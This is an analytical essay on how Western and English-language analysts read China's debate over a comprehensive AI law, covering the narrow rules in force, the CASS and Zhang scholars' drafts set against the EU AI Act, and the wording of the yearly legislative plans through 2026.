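# How Western China-watchers have read China's debate over a comprehensive AI law

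## China's AI rules, the proposed law and the analysts who follow it

China regulates artificial intelligence through separate rules, each covering one application or problem, such as recommendation algorithms or chatbots. It has no general AI law. In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the State Council (China's cabinet) put an Artificial Intelligence Law on its yearly legislative plan. It did so quietly, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a set of expert comments from a Stanford University project. More than three years later, no official draft has appeared. On 3 November 2026, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation. China still had no unified national AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a business-press report from the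 next day.

Analysts who explain Chinese policy in English disagree about why the law has not passed. It may only be delayed, or the leadership may have decided that narrow rules are enough for now and kept the law on its legislative lists without much intention of passing it soon. There is little evidence either way, because ministries draft bills in private. The answer also matters outside China. Sheehan (2023) argued in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that Chinese AI rules spread through Chinese exports, as the default settings of products that other countries buy, and compared the potential influence of a national law to that of the European Union's AI Act.

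### Laws and lesser rules

In China a law, in the strict sense, comes from the legislature. The full National People's Congress (NPC) meets once a year, so its Standing Committee, a smaller permanent body, reviews and passes most laws. One step down are administrative regulations, which the State Council issues. Ministries and other central regulators issue their own rules below that, alone or jointly, and the AI-specific rules now in force all come from this level. (The European vocabulary is a trap here. An EU "regulation" such as the AI Act is legislation that the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt together, so its nearest Chinese counterpart is a law.)

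A bill normally goes before the Standing Committee up to three times, and it can move quickly once it gets there. A draft law against cross-border corruption had its first reading in late August 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported its adoption on 6 November, about ten weeks later. At the August session, lawmakers also considered a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, and at the November session they ratified an agreement on establishing a World AI Cooperation Organization. The AI Law has not had a first reading. It is held up at the earlier stage, when ministries and the State Council settle a draft, which outsiders see almost nothing of.

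A law would bring heavier penalties. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, a ministry acting alone can create only warnings, public reprimands and fines up to a ceiling set by the State Council. A statute can set much higher fines. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, for example, allows fines of up to 5% of a company's annual turnover. The narrow rules get round the ministry limit by relying on existing laws. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, explains that the generative AI rules import duties from the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. A company that breaches those duties faces the penalties in those laws. But this works only for harms that the older laws cover, and a harm such as a user's emotional dependence on a chatbot is hard to fit under any of the three.

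Lower-level rules also need a legal basis in higher-level ones. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator behind most of the narrow rules, released a second public draft of revised rules for internet services in *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026). Article 1 names the Cybersecurity Law as their basis, and the CAC reworked the text after the legislature amended that law. An AI Law would give AI rules their own legal basis. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, a ministry's rules cannot create a new permit requirement, so the government permits for risky AI that some Chinese scholars have proposed would need a higher-level legal instrument.

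China has no dedicated AI regulator. The CAC leads, but the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the industry and helps write its standards, the market regulator polices unfair competition and misleading claims, the Ministry of Public Security deals with fraud, and health and finance have their own supervisors. One ministry cannot give orders to another, so rules that cover more than one ministry's area need several signatures. 郭 (2026) reported in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* that five bodies, among them the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry, jointly issued the 2026 rules on humanlike AI. A law could divide the work among these regulators or create a new agency, as one of the scholars' drafts proposes.

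A State Council regulation could also do much of this without a vote in the legislature, which gives Beijing a middle option. It can create permits and larger fines. The draft internet rules, which would have that rank, already assign duties to the CAC, the telecoms authorities, the police and the state security agencies.

### The narrow rules in force

Legal 500 describes the present method as "small-incision" legislation: regulators take one technology or risk at a time and write a rule for it. These are the main AI-specific rules in force in November 2026, going by Legal 500 and the law firm Latham & Watkins:

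| Subject | In force from | What the rules demand |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 1 March 2022 | Providers whose services can sway public opinion file their algorithms and assess their security; users can switch personalised recommendations off |
| Deep synthesis (deepfakes, cloned voices and other synthetic media) | 10 January 2023 | Providers verify users' real names, manage content and mark it as synthetic |
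| Generative AI services | 15 August 2023 | Providers serving the public use lawful training data, prevent unlawful or discriminatory output and handle complaints |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | 1 September 2025 | AI-generated content carries a visible label and a hidden one in its metadata; platforms check for the hidden one |
| Ethics review (trial measures) | March 2026 | Organisations set up ethics committees; outside experts may also have to review certain high-risk work |
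| Humanlike interactive services | 15 July 2026 | Providers disclose that the user is dealing with an AI, guard against emotional dependence and protect minors |

Technical standards fill in the detail. A mandatory national standard, for instance, specifies how to attach the labels.

The rules build on one another. The rules on recommendation algorithms created a registry in which companies tell the government how they train and deploy an algorithm, including which datasets they use, and complete a security self-assessment. The rules on deep synthesis and generative AI used the same registry, and the 2026 rules on humanlike services also require algorithm filing. Sheehan compares such tools to scaffolding because each makes the next rule easier to write, and he thought they were particularly useful to a government preparing a national AI law.

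Chinese AI rules can change a good deal between draft and final version. In April 2023 the CAC proposed that generative AI providers ensure that both training data and output be "true and accurate", a requirement that Sheehan thought chatbots might never meet. The final rules, which took effect that August, were much less restrictive and exempted research and development that the public cannot access. A scholars' draft is an even weaker basis for inferring the content of the AI Law, since the CAC's draft was official and only months from adoption.

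Companies respond to these rules. Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* that ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable customised features in their chatbots Doubao and Qwen in July 2026, just before the humanlike-AI rules took effect. Those rules require a safety assessment before launch and another when a service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones, according to Latham & Watkins. The CAC also launched a nationwide enforcement campaign in April, whose targets included missing filings and missing labels. The Communist Party's leaders can disregard the rules, but ByteDance evidently feels bound by them. All this counts against a view that Sheehan was already complaining about in 2023, that the leaders' freedom to disregard Chinese AI rules makes them meaningless.

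The rules now cover more subjects too. The early ones dealt largely with controlling online information, although the rule on recommendation algorithms also protected delivery workers from harsh scheduling and shoppers from excessive price discrimination. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Washington think tank where Sheehan works, described the draft rules on humanlike AI as a significant move toward addressing broader social risks. Their reach would depend on whether regulators applied them only to companion apps or to virtually all chatbots. CGTN (2026) reported that the final rules forbid providers from offering minors virtual companions or romantic partners.

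Two other subjects are less settled. Draft rules on digital virtual humans are still out for comment. Legal 500 and Zhao's *China's new AI rules* both say that new measures in 2026 address AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little human intervention. But Legal 500 omits agents from its list of areas covered by the current administrative measures, so the document on agents may be guidance rather than a binding rule.

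### The EU AI Act

The usual point of comparison for a Chinese AI Law is the EU AI Act of 2024, which covers AI across sectors in a single text and sorts uses by risk. The European Commission counts nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. A high-risk tier covers uses such as hiring, exam scoring, credit and policing, where providers must manage risks, document the system and provide for human oversight before they put it on the market. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to disclosure duties, and the many remaining AI systems face no new duties. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have had separate duties on transparency and copyright since August 2025, and providers of models that may pose systemic risks must also assess and reduce those risks. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk tier because the technical standards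 and national authorities needed for compliance were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, applies the high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, as the law firm Cooley explains. The same regulation added the ninth ban, which covers systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material and applies from 2 December 2026. Most of the disclosure duties took effect in August 2026 as planned, as did the power of the EU's AI Office to fine providers of general-purpose models. Providers of generative systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to make their output machine-identifiable.

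### The analysts

A handful of organisations do much of the English-language work on the AI Law, and they work from different materials.

At Carnegie, Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer read policy documents, state media and scholarly writing in Chinese, and do fieldwork in China. Sheehan calls his method reverse engineering. He starts from a finished rule, breaks it into its terms and requirements, and traces each one back to whoever first proposed it. He traces "algorithmic recommendation" to a Party backlash in 2017 against ByteDance's news and media apps, and "deep synthesis" to Tencent, which popularised the term as a milder substitute for "deepfakes". The method is harder to apply to a law with no official text, because the analyst has only the ideas of scholars and think tanks to work from and has to guess which will survive review by the ministries.

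Stanford's DigiChina project mainly translates and analyses Chinese-language sources. It also runs forums in which several specialists comment on one document or event, so readers can compare interpretations. Six people share the byline of its August 2023 forum on an unofficial draft of the AI Law. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University is useful here mainly for its English translations of whole Chinese documents, which other analysts then debate.

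Concordia AI is a social enterprise in Beijing that writes in English about AI safety and governance in China. It works alongside the Chinese experts whose views it reports, which gives it access to them but may also give it a reason to be tactful about what they say.

NPC Observer follows the legislature's own plans, agendas, published bills and votes. These records are the firmest evidence of where a bill stands, but they show little of what happens before it reaches the legislature. Trivium, a consultancy, sells briefings on Chinese policy to subscribers, so much of its reasoning is not public and its predictions are hard to check afterwards.

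"Western" fits some of these analysts loosely. Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation, Trivium has staff in China, and the English-language debate relies heavily on Chinese lawyers and academics. The analysts all write for English-speaking readers and have no official part in drafting the law. They had no government text to read, so they started with the drafts that Chinese scholars had published.

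## What analysts found in the scholars' drafts, and how they compared them with the EU AI Act

The State Council's 2023 listing prompted Chinese scholars to write their own versions of the law. Zhou Hui, deputy director of the cyber law office at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), led the team that published the first one that August. The team called its 73 articles a model law, offered them as a reference for legislators and promised revisions. Concordia AI organised the English translation, which DigiChina published as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). A second group, of seven scholars including Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law, published a 96-article draft in March 2024. CSET published its translation in May as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues,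 2024).

### The CASS Model Law

The Model Law is built around a negative list of AI products and services that need a government permit. The term comes from Chinese economic policy, where a negative list names the industries closed or restricted to investors and leaves the rest open. Under the Model Law, the provider of anything not on the list only has to file some information within ten working days of launch. A permit applicant must be a legal entity established in mainland China with a Chinese citizen in charge. It also needs specialist staff for safety and human supervision, an emergency plan and a security assessment. The regulator has ten working days for a preliminary check and 45 days for a decision, which it can extend by ten.

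Article 23 leaves writing the list to the regulator, which would weigh how important AI is to the economy and society and how much harm would follow if someone attacked, tampered with or misused it. The government would have to publish the list at least six months before the law took effect.

DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), the August forum that Graham Webster introduced, collected comments on this text from five specialists. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI saw some resemblance to the EU AI Act, then still under negotiation, because both treat AI differently according to risk. Mingli Shi thought the draft's effect depended on its list, since a long or vague one could hold the technology back, which the drafters meant to avoid. Shi also wrote that the draft had no criteria for the list. Article 23 does contain some, but they are too broad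 to answer the objection. The writer Johanna Costigan, another contributor, called the listed items "off-limits", which is too strong because a company can get a permit for them.

Zhou's comparison holds for the sorting by risk but not for how risky products are then regulated. Under the EU AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance and then put the product on the market without applying for a permit. Article 24 of the CASS draft requires a permit before research and development begins, whereas the EU exempts research that precedes a product's release. China's generative AI rules have a similar exemption, so on this point the scholars were stricter than both the EU and the CAC.

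Under Article 43, developers of foundation models, which companies can adapt to many tasks, would have to set up an independent body, composed mainly of outsiders, to supervise the model's development. The developers themselves would also have to publish a social responsibility report every year, though Zhou attributes this duty to the outside body. For products on the negative list, Article 25 also requires staff with expertise in human supervision, and Article 50 requires providers to ensure that people can intervene or take over at any time while a system is running automatically.

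Zhou read these provisions as further evidence of "a degree of convergence" between Chinese and international experts on frontier risks, the dangers of the most advanced models. Article 43 is weak support for that, because its wording closely follows Article 58 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which is about the power of big platforms. Article 58 already requires large internet platforms to set up an outside supervisory body, publish social responsibility reports and stop serving merchants that seriously break the law. Qiheng Chen, another contributor, also connected Article 43 with corporate power, reading it as a recognition that foundation model companies act as gatekeepers. The human-control clauses support Zhou's reading better, although they could apply equally to driverless taxis. Zhou also relied on evidence beyond the draft, as Concordia AI was collecting statements by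 Chinese experts who worried about frontier risks.

Chen most liked how the Model Law divided duties along the supply chain. The generative AI rules treat the company that builds a model and the company that sells a chatbot based on it as the same kind of "service provider". Under the Model Law, the seller would have most of the duties, but the model's developer would have to help it explain decisions and assess risks, and could not use contract terms or claims of business secrecy to avoid doing so. Chen's main complaint was that open-source models got no special treatment. Researchers who release a model may not be able to afford ongoing compliance work, and open models put competitive pressure on dominant firms that keep their best models closed.

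The draft's National AI Office would be responsible for both developing and regulating AI. It is meant to solve the problem of several agencies all claiming authority over one subject, which Chinese lawyers describe with the old image of nine dragons governing the water. Shi doubted that a new office would be enough. Scholars had also argued for a dedicated privacy agency, and the 2021 privacy law gave the CAC a coordinating role, yet supervision of privacy remained split among several regulators. Shi thought the office could succeed only if it had real powers of its own and the existing agencies lost some of theirs. The Model Law meets the first condition, since the office could write rules, investigate, suspend products and impose fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 4% of the previous year's revenue. But Article 12 only requires the other departments to cooperate closely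 according to their existing responsibilities, so they would keep all their powers. Chen thought the boundaries between agencies would be hard to draw until someone had identified which harms from AI existing laws cannot deal with.

Hunter Dorwart, then at the law firm Bird & Bird, considered what the draft would mean for a company that has to comply with it. Dorwart found roles similar to those in the EU AI Act (developers, providers, users) but no list of prohibited applications. The draft indeed has no such list, although Article 14 forbids certain content, such as incitement to subvert state power. Dorwart worried more about overlap with data law, which could leave a company with two sets of filings and security assessments. The company would also have to work out how the privacy law's distinction between a company and the contractors who process its data relates to the AI draft's distinction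 between developers and providers, since the two don't correspond exactly.

Costigan contrasted the draft with the "zero-regulation approach" of the United States, where technology leaders were signing open letters about distant catastrophes. The CASS scholars, by comparison, had written down concrete duties. One of them, Wang Jun, argued that clear obligations would help the industry by making consumers trust it. Costigan's contrast is fair about the scholars' seriousness, but it compares an unofficial proposal with another country's actual law. China's narrow rules would have made a better comparison, and neither country had a comprehensive AI law. Costigan added that the new transparency might benefit the party-state more than the public.

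Zhou Hui's team quickly revised the text, releasing version 1.1 on 7 September 2023, according to the law firm Akin Gump's notice *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023). A much broader team drafted version 2.0, unveiled on 16 April 2024. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) counted 20 universities and research academies and reported that the drafters included government advisers on AI legislation. The drafters kept the combination of a negative list and filing.

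Version 3.0 of June 2025 still has the list, but the additions mostly help industry. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, a summary by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, describes tax incentives for small and medium-sized companies, incentives for open source and a "safe harbor" that limits liability for generative AI. The draft also adds protection for whistleblowers, rights for end users and a procedure for checking whether old and new rules still suit the technology. Chen had asked for relief for open-source developers in 2023, and by 2025 the drafters had moved some way toward this.

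### The Zhang draft

The draft by Zhang Linghan's group has no negative list. Its stricter duties apply to "critical AI", which Article 50 defines by category: AI in critical information infrastructure, AI with a significant effect on people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use. The group did not specify that level. Developers and providers of critical AI would need a dedicated security unit, a named person in charge, an emergency plan and a risk assessment at least once a year. They would also have to register, but would need a permit only where another law or regulation required one. These duties resemble those that China's Cybersecurity Law already imposes on operators of critical information infrastructure, so here too the scholars were extending a Chinese model.

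The rules on liability are more elaborate than in the CASS text. When ordinary AI causes damage, the provider pays if it has failed to meet its duties under the law. For critical AI, the provider pays unless it can show that it was not at fault, a burden the CASS text had placed on providers of all AI. A provider that learns that a customer is using its service to infringe someone's rights must act or share the liability. A company that knew of a significant safety risk and did nothing may face punitive damages, but one that has an effective compliance system and cooperates with investigators can have its penalties reduced or cancelled.

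Article 24 would let developers train models on copyrighted material without permission or payment if the use differs from the material's original purpose, does not interfere with its normal use and does not unreasonably harm the owner. Developers would also have to mark the source of the data conspicuously, which is difficult for a model trained on billions of web pages. European copyright law instead lets rights holders opt out of commercial text and data mining, and the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting such opt-outs.

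Article 95 of the Zhang draft exempts free and open-source AI from the whole law, along with scientific research and personal use. But Article 90 separately exempts open-source foundation models from one kind of shared liability, which they would hardly need if the law did not apply to them. The group did not define "free" or "open-source", but perhaps Article 95 covers only models that are both, while Article 90 also protects open models that earn money.

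Article 77 bears on Jason Zhou's point about frontier risks more directly than anything in the CASS text. It requires developers of "AGI" to make it safe through "value alignment" and other technical means, assess it regularly and report the results. However, the translators warn that the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, and the group defines it as AI with broad cognitive abilities that can be applied in multiple fields, which would probably include today's chatbots. Still, Article 77 shows that Chinese legal drafters were using the term "alignment" by early 2024.

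### The drafts beside the EU AI Act

The table compares the two Chinese texts with the EU AI Act as it stands after the 2026 amendments.

| | CASS Model Law 1.0 | Zhang draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for strict duties | A place on the negative list, which the regulator would write later | "Critical AI": infrastructure, serious effects on individuals, large foundation models | Listed high-risk uses and AI in regulated products; separate duties for models with systemic risk |
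| Banned uses | No list, though some content is illegal | No list, though some uses have limits | Nine banned practices |
| General-purpose models | Outside supervisory body and yearly report | Critical AI duties above an unspecified size | Transparency and copyright duties; risk assessment and reduction for the most powerful |
| Regulator | New National AI Office | Existing departments under a coordination mechanism | EU AI Office for general-purpose models; mainly national authorities for the rest |
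| Open source | No exemption | Excluded if free and open-source | Partial exemption, which models with systemic risk lose |

The EU AI Act and the Zhang draft differ on which uses to ban. The Act prohibits social scoring, for example, while Article 76 of the draft would allow AI in social credit ratings, provided the ratings did not infringe people's equal access to public services or their other lawful rights.

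Comparing the drafts with the EU AI Act only by risk and duties also leaves out a good part of the Chinese texts, which are partly industrial policy and partly trade defence. The Zhang draft devotes 18 of its 96 articles to promoting AI, including provisions on computing power, public data, insurance, tax credits and education, and the CASS draft devotes eight of 73. The EU AI Act has some support for small companies and supervised testing, but nothing on this scale. Both Chinese drafts would also authorise countermeasures against countries that discriminate against China in AI.

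Suppose a company trains a large AI model and puts its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, online for anyone to download for free. Such an open-weight model is a useful test case because leading Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release models this way.

Under the CASS Model Law, the company would have to set up the outside supervisory body and publish the yearly report. If models of this kind were on the negative list, it would have needed a permit before starting development; otherwise it would have to file after release. Some of its duties would be nearly impossible to carry out, because it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Article 43 requires it to cut off other developers who seriously break the law, and Article 34 requires it to suspend a product with an unresolved flaw. The drafters seem to have had in mind models that run on the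 developer's own servers.

Under the Zhang draft, the same release would probably be exempt, however powerful the model, as long as it counted as free and open-source. Whether it did could be disputed, because many developers of open-weight models restrict commercial use or keep the training data secret. If the company also sold access to the model through its own servers, the paid service would presumably be covered. The company would have seven working days to register once the authorities had notified it that its model was critical AI.

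If the company released the model in the EU, its duties would depend on the model's size. A smaller open model is exempt from most documentation duties, but its provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Such a model does not qualify for the open-source exemption, and its provider has to test it, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The most powerful open models therefore gain the most from the Zhang draft's exemption, since they don't qualify for the EU's.

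### How far the drafts predict a law

Webster's introduction to the 2023 forum gives an example of how little a scholars' draft may shape the final law, even when the government asks for it. In the early 2000s, a government office asked a team at CASS to work on a personal information law, and the team produced a draft in 2005. The effort then stalled for years. When officials resumed it in the late 2010s, technology and the surrounding law had changed so much that the draft no longer suited its purpose, and little of it is visible in the statute that took effect in 2021.

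This is only one case, and Webster also noted that scholars' drafts sometimes feed directly into official bills. The AI drafters also have ties to government. Besides the advisers on version 2.0, one author of the Zhang draft works at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. Their drafts are therefore good evidence of which options officials have heard about, but much weaker evidence of which ones the ministries will accept.

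Points on which the two teams agree should be a somewhat safer guide than the rest. Both propose stricter duties for important systems, some form of registration, special treatment of foundation models, supervised trials, and fines of 4% or 5% of turnover for serious violations. Much of this was already in Chinese data and cybersecurity law, which an official drafter could copy without reading either text. The teams differ on permits, open source and a new agency. Members of both contributed to *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a joint discussion whose editors observed that most scholars wanted faster legislation but still disagreed considerably about its aims, structure and specific rules.

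China's approach has so far been closer to what Zhang's group proposed on the question of an agency. It still has no National AI Office, and existing regulators share the work, as with the 2026 rules on humanlike AI. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on how judges should handle AI disputes. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explained in CCTV's *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that liability under the opinion depends on fault and that open-source developers get an exemption, because they give their work away and cannot control what others do with it. This is close to the Zhang draft, though the court may well have reached it independently, and it leaves less for an AI Law to settle.

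In *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use case studies of autonomous driving and financial AI to argue that Chinese regulation tends to begin with local pilot projects and grow into national standards. If so, the pilots may be a better guide to a future statute than the scholars' drafts. The paper also analyses the Model Law, but this is hardly an outside assessment, since at least four of the paper's five authors are among the listed creators of version 3.0.

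Scholars were still producing new drafts in the autumn of 2026. Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes issued one with eight chapters and 99 articles. Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026), published on 1 October, reported that the team had cut it from 174 articles over almost half a year and five rounds of revision. According to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026), the draft covers questions such as whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission, who is liable for a chatbot's errors, and how the victim of a face-swapped video can gather evidence. Scholars whom Caixin interviewed thought the draft protected users' rights while addressing companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. Dorwart had warned in 2023 that an AI Law would add a second layer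 of filings and assessments. Three years later, companies were complaining about duplication even though China still had no such law, presumably because of the narrow rules.

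## How analysts read the yearly legislative plans

Each spring the State Council and the NPC Standing Committee publish lists of the legislation they plan to work on. The State Council's plan covers the bills that ministries are preparing for the legislature and the regulations that the council will issue itself. The Standing Committee's plan covers the bills it expects to review, whoever drafted them. Analysts have read both lists closely, and small changes in wording have altered their view of the AI Law's prospects.

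### How the plans rank bills

The State Council puts its priorities in a numbered list and names the ministry drafting each bill. A long paragraph below the list covers bills that ministries are "preparing" to submit, but it doesn't name the drafters.

The Standing Committee sorts bills into those already under review, those due for a first review, and preparatory projects. Its 2026 plan, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), lists 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first review. The bodies responsible for preparatory projects are to continue research and drafting, and the Standing Committee will review the results only "as circumstances allow" (视情). NPC Observer (2024), which calls these backup projects, thought most would eventually pass but were unlikely to come up for review within the year.

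A high rank in the yearly plan does not guarantee that a bill will be reviewed that year. The Standing Committee scheduled a first review of a new Financial Law in its 2025 plan and had to schedule it again in 2026. Some bills move faster than their rank suggests. In March 2026, the Standing Committee's chairman, Zhao Leji, told the full NPC that lawmakers had reviewed drafts on Antarctic activities, state-owned assets and medical security over the past year (*Report on the Work of the Standing Committee*, 2026). All three had been preparatory projects in the 2025 plan. The Telecommunications Law, however, was a backup project in 2023 and remains one.

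A bill can also drop out of one plan because it has made progress. The lawyer Aaron Wininger noted in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) that the plan did not include the revised Trademark Law. Changhao Wei, who runs NPC Observer, pointed out that the bill was in the Standing Committee's plan. It had already reached the legislature, so the ministries had nothing left to submit. Readers therefore have to check both plans to know where a bill stands.

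The Standing Committee also adopts a plan for each five-year term. The current one, which NPC Observer (2023) translated in full, came out on 7 September 2023 and runs to 2028. An AI law is not among the 79 bills named in its top category. A paragraph after the list allows the legislature to take up unlisted projects that the Party leadership wants, including any needed for "the healthy development of artificial intelligence". This still gave AI a higher priority than it had in the previous five-year plan, which placed it among topics for further research.

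In its analysis of the plan, NPC Observer (2023) wrote that an AI law would have the same priority as a named bill in the top category, but that the legislature would not necessarily consider one. The two previous legislatures had reviewed about 75% of their top-category bills, but that figure counts named bills, so it is of little use in predicting whether an AI law will be reviewed. The legislature's education and science committee seems to have ranked AI legislation lower. According to Changhao Wei (2025) in *February 2025*, an issue of the NPC Observer newsletter, the committee described it as a research project in the five-year plan.

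### The wording since 2023

The AI Law was first listed in June 2023, though some accounts say May. The State Council (2023) released its plan on 6 June, and the accompanying list, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), includes a draft Artificial Intelligence Law. The May date may come from confusion with the Standing Committee's plan, which appeared on 29 May, but NPC Observer's *China's National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023) mentions no AI law in that plan.

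The table shows the two bodies' entries side by side. The 2024 wording comes from translations by National Law Review and NPC Observer. Concordia AI translated the State Council's phrase for 2025, and China IP Law Update translated its phrase for 2026.

| Year | State Council | NPC Standing Committee |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | "Draft Artificial Intelligence Law" (人工智能法草案), among bills being prepared for submission | No AI law in the yearly plan |
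| 2024 | "Draft Artificial Intelligence Law", again being prepared for submission | Research on "legislative projects on issues such as", among others, "the healthy development of artificial intelligence" |
| 2025 | "Advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI"; no AI bill on the list | Legislative projects on the "healthy development of AI" (人工智能健康发展), among the preparatory projects |
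| 2026 | "Comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence will be accelerated"; no AI bill on the list | The same phrase as in 2025, still among the preparatory projects |

The Standing Committee did not list an AI Law by name in any of these plans. It put AI at the end of the preparatory projects, in a clause with subjects such as taxation and online abuse. Such an entry can quickly become a bill. In 2024 the Standing Committee mentioned a "comprehensive law on finance" in the same sentence as AI, and a year later it listed the Financial Law for a first review, while AI has remained at the end of the preparatory projects for three years.

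Early press reports read too much into the 2023 listing. Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) reported that the State Council would submit a draft that year. Coco Feng's *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023* (2023), in the South China Morning Post, also took the plan to mean that a draft would come within the year. TechNode (2023) was more careful and noted that the government had set no specific timeline. The AI Law was one of 34 bills in the unnumbered paragraph, below 17 priority bills, so there was little reason to expect it in 2023. Two other bills from that paragraph, on national parks and hazardous chemicals, became law only in 2025.

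### The change in 2025

The State Council's list for 2025, *《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2025), has 16 priority bills and another 25 in preparation. The draft AI Law is in neither group, and the Standing Committee had not received it, so its absence meant that it had lost priority, unlike the Trademark Law's absence from the list a year later.

Trivium responded the next day with *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025), which told subscribers that the law "did not advance on the priority ladder". This is correct but understates the change, since the State Council had taken the draft off its list.

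Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China (2025), called the change from a named draft to general "legislative work" an apparent step back, but concluded that Beijing had not abandoned the law. Concordia AI expected policymakers to start with quick rules for specific needs and work toward broader legislation over time. It relied partly on essays by Zhang Linghan, who argued that the approach was evolving rather than stalling. Zhang is well informed but, having led one of the scholars' drafts, hardly neutral on whether the law is still being pursued.

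In the February 2025 newsletter, Changhao Wei reported that the legislature's education and science committee had disclosed that the Ministry of Science and Technology was leading the drafting of an AI Law and had produced a "framework draft". Analysts could not have learned from the plans alone that a ministry had been given the job and had started on it. Still, a framework draft may be little more than an outline, and the State Council dropped the law from its list only a few months after the committee's report. When the committees next reported, Changhao Wei (2026), in *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, counted the AI Law among the proposals with no meaningful news.

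A legal guide from Chambers went further than Concordia AI, describing recent legislative work as having "pivoted" from a standalone law toward promoting AI within the existing legal system. That was a reasonable inference from the 2025 list. It has been harder to defend since May 2026, when the State Council called for comprehensive legislation, although work on adding AI provisions to other laws has also continued.

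### Concordia AI's forecast for 2026

The first official statements of 2026 were cautious. In the March work report, Zhao Leji promised to "strengthen legislative research in artificial intelligence and other sectors". China Daily reported that the equivalent passage a year earlier had named AI together with the digital economy and big data. Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, told Global Times (2026) that AI legislation was a global problem and that China had to balance regulating the technology with supporting it.

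On 12 March the justice minister, He Rong, also promised faster research on AI legislation. The minister gave no date for an AI law but said the government would introduce regulations on airspace management that year, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). Trivium's *China to speed up efforts on AI regulation* (2026) described the AI promise in the same way. Concordia AI translated it as a pledge to "accelerate research and legislation", which is somewhat stronger than Xinhua's version.

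In *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), published in AI Safety in China, Concordia AI judged that the wording of the Standing Committee's work report did not suggest an imminent AI Law. AI now had its own sentence in the report, but Concordia AI found the substance unchanged. It thought the NPC's detailed legislative plans would be a more meaningful signal, and that lawmakers were more likely to keep adding AI provisions to existing laws. They had done this in 2025 with the Cybersecurity Law, whose new Article 20, according to Legal 500, requires the state to support AI innovation while strengthening ethical governance, risk prevention and supervision.

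Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) reported that both detailed plans came out on 11 May. The Standing Committee repeated its 2025 phrase about AI word for word and left it among the preparatory projects, while the State Council promised to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation. The State Council also promised better legislation on data, computing power, algorithms, intellectual property, network security and supply chains, and rules for the main uses of AI.

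The forecast has held so far. No AI bill had reached the legislature by early November, and in August lawmakers considered the traffic law revision with its chapter on autonomous vehicles, the kind of addition Concordia AI expected. Its advice about where to look for a signal was less useful, because a reader who followed it and checked only the NPC's plan would have missed the State Council's stronger language.

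The Standing Committee's plan is also older than its publication date suggests. The committee's leaders approved the 2026 version in principle on 24 December 2025 and revised it on 20 April, so much of it probably predates the March work report that it was supposed to clarify. NPC Observer (2024) warned about an earlier year that the March report is only a preview and that the final plan can differ from it.

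The State Council's stronger language on AI legislation in 2026 appears only in the plan's preface. The list that follows has 14 priority bills and 28 in preparation, none of them on AI. It also has no AI regulation, although it includes the revised rules on internet services that the CAC is drafting. In 2023 the State Council had promised less but had listed a draft AI Law. An unlisted AI bill could still emerge, because the plan's final section leaves room for projects that the Party leadership or the State Council may assign later. But the State Council did not put one even among the 28 bills in preparation, where a listing would have committed it to very little. The preface is therefore better evidence that AI legislation had political attention than that a bill was close.

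### One law or many

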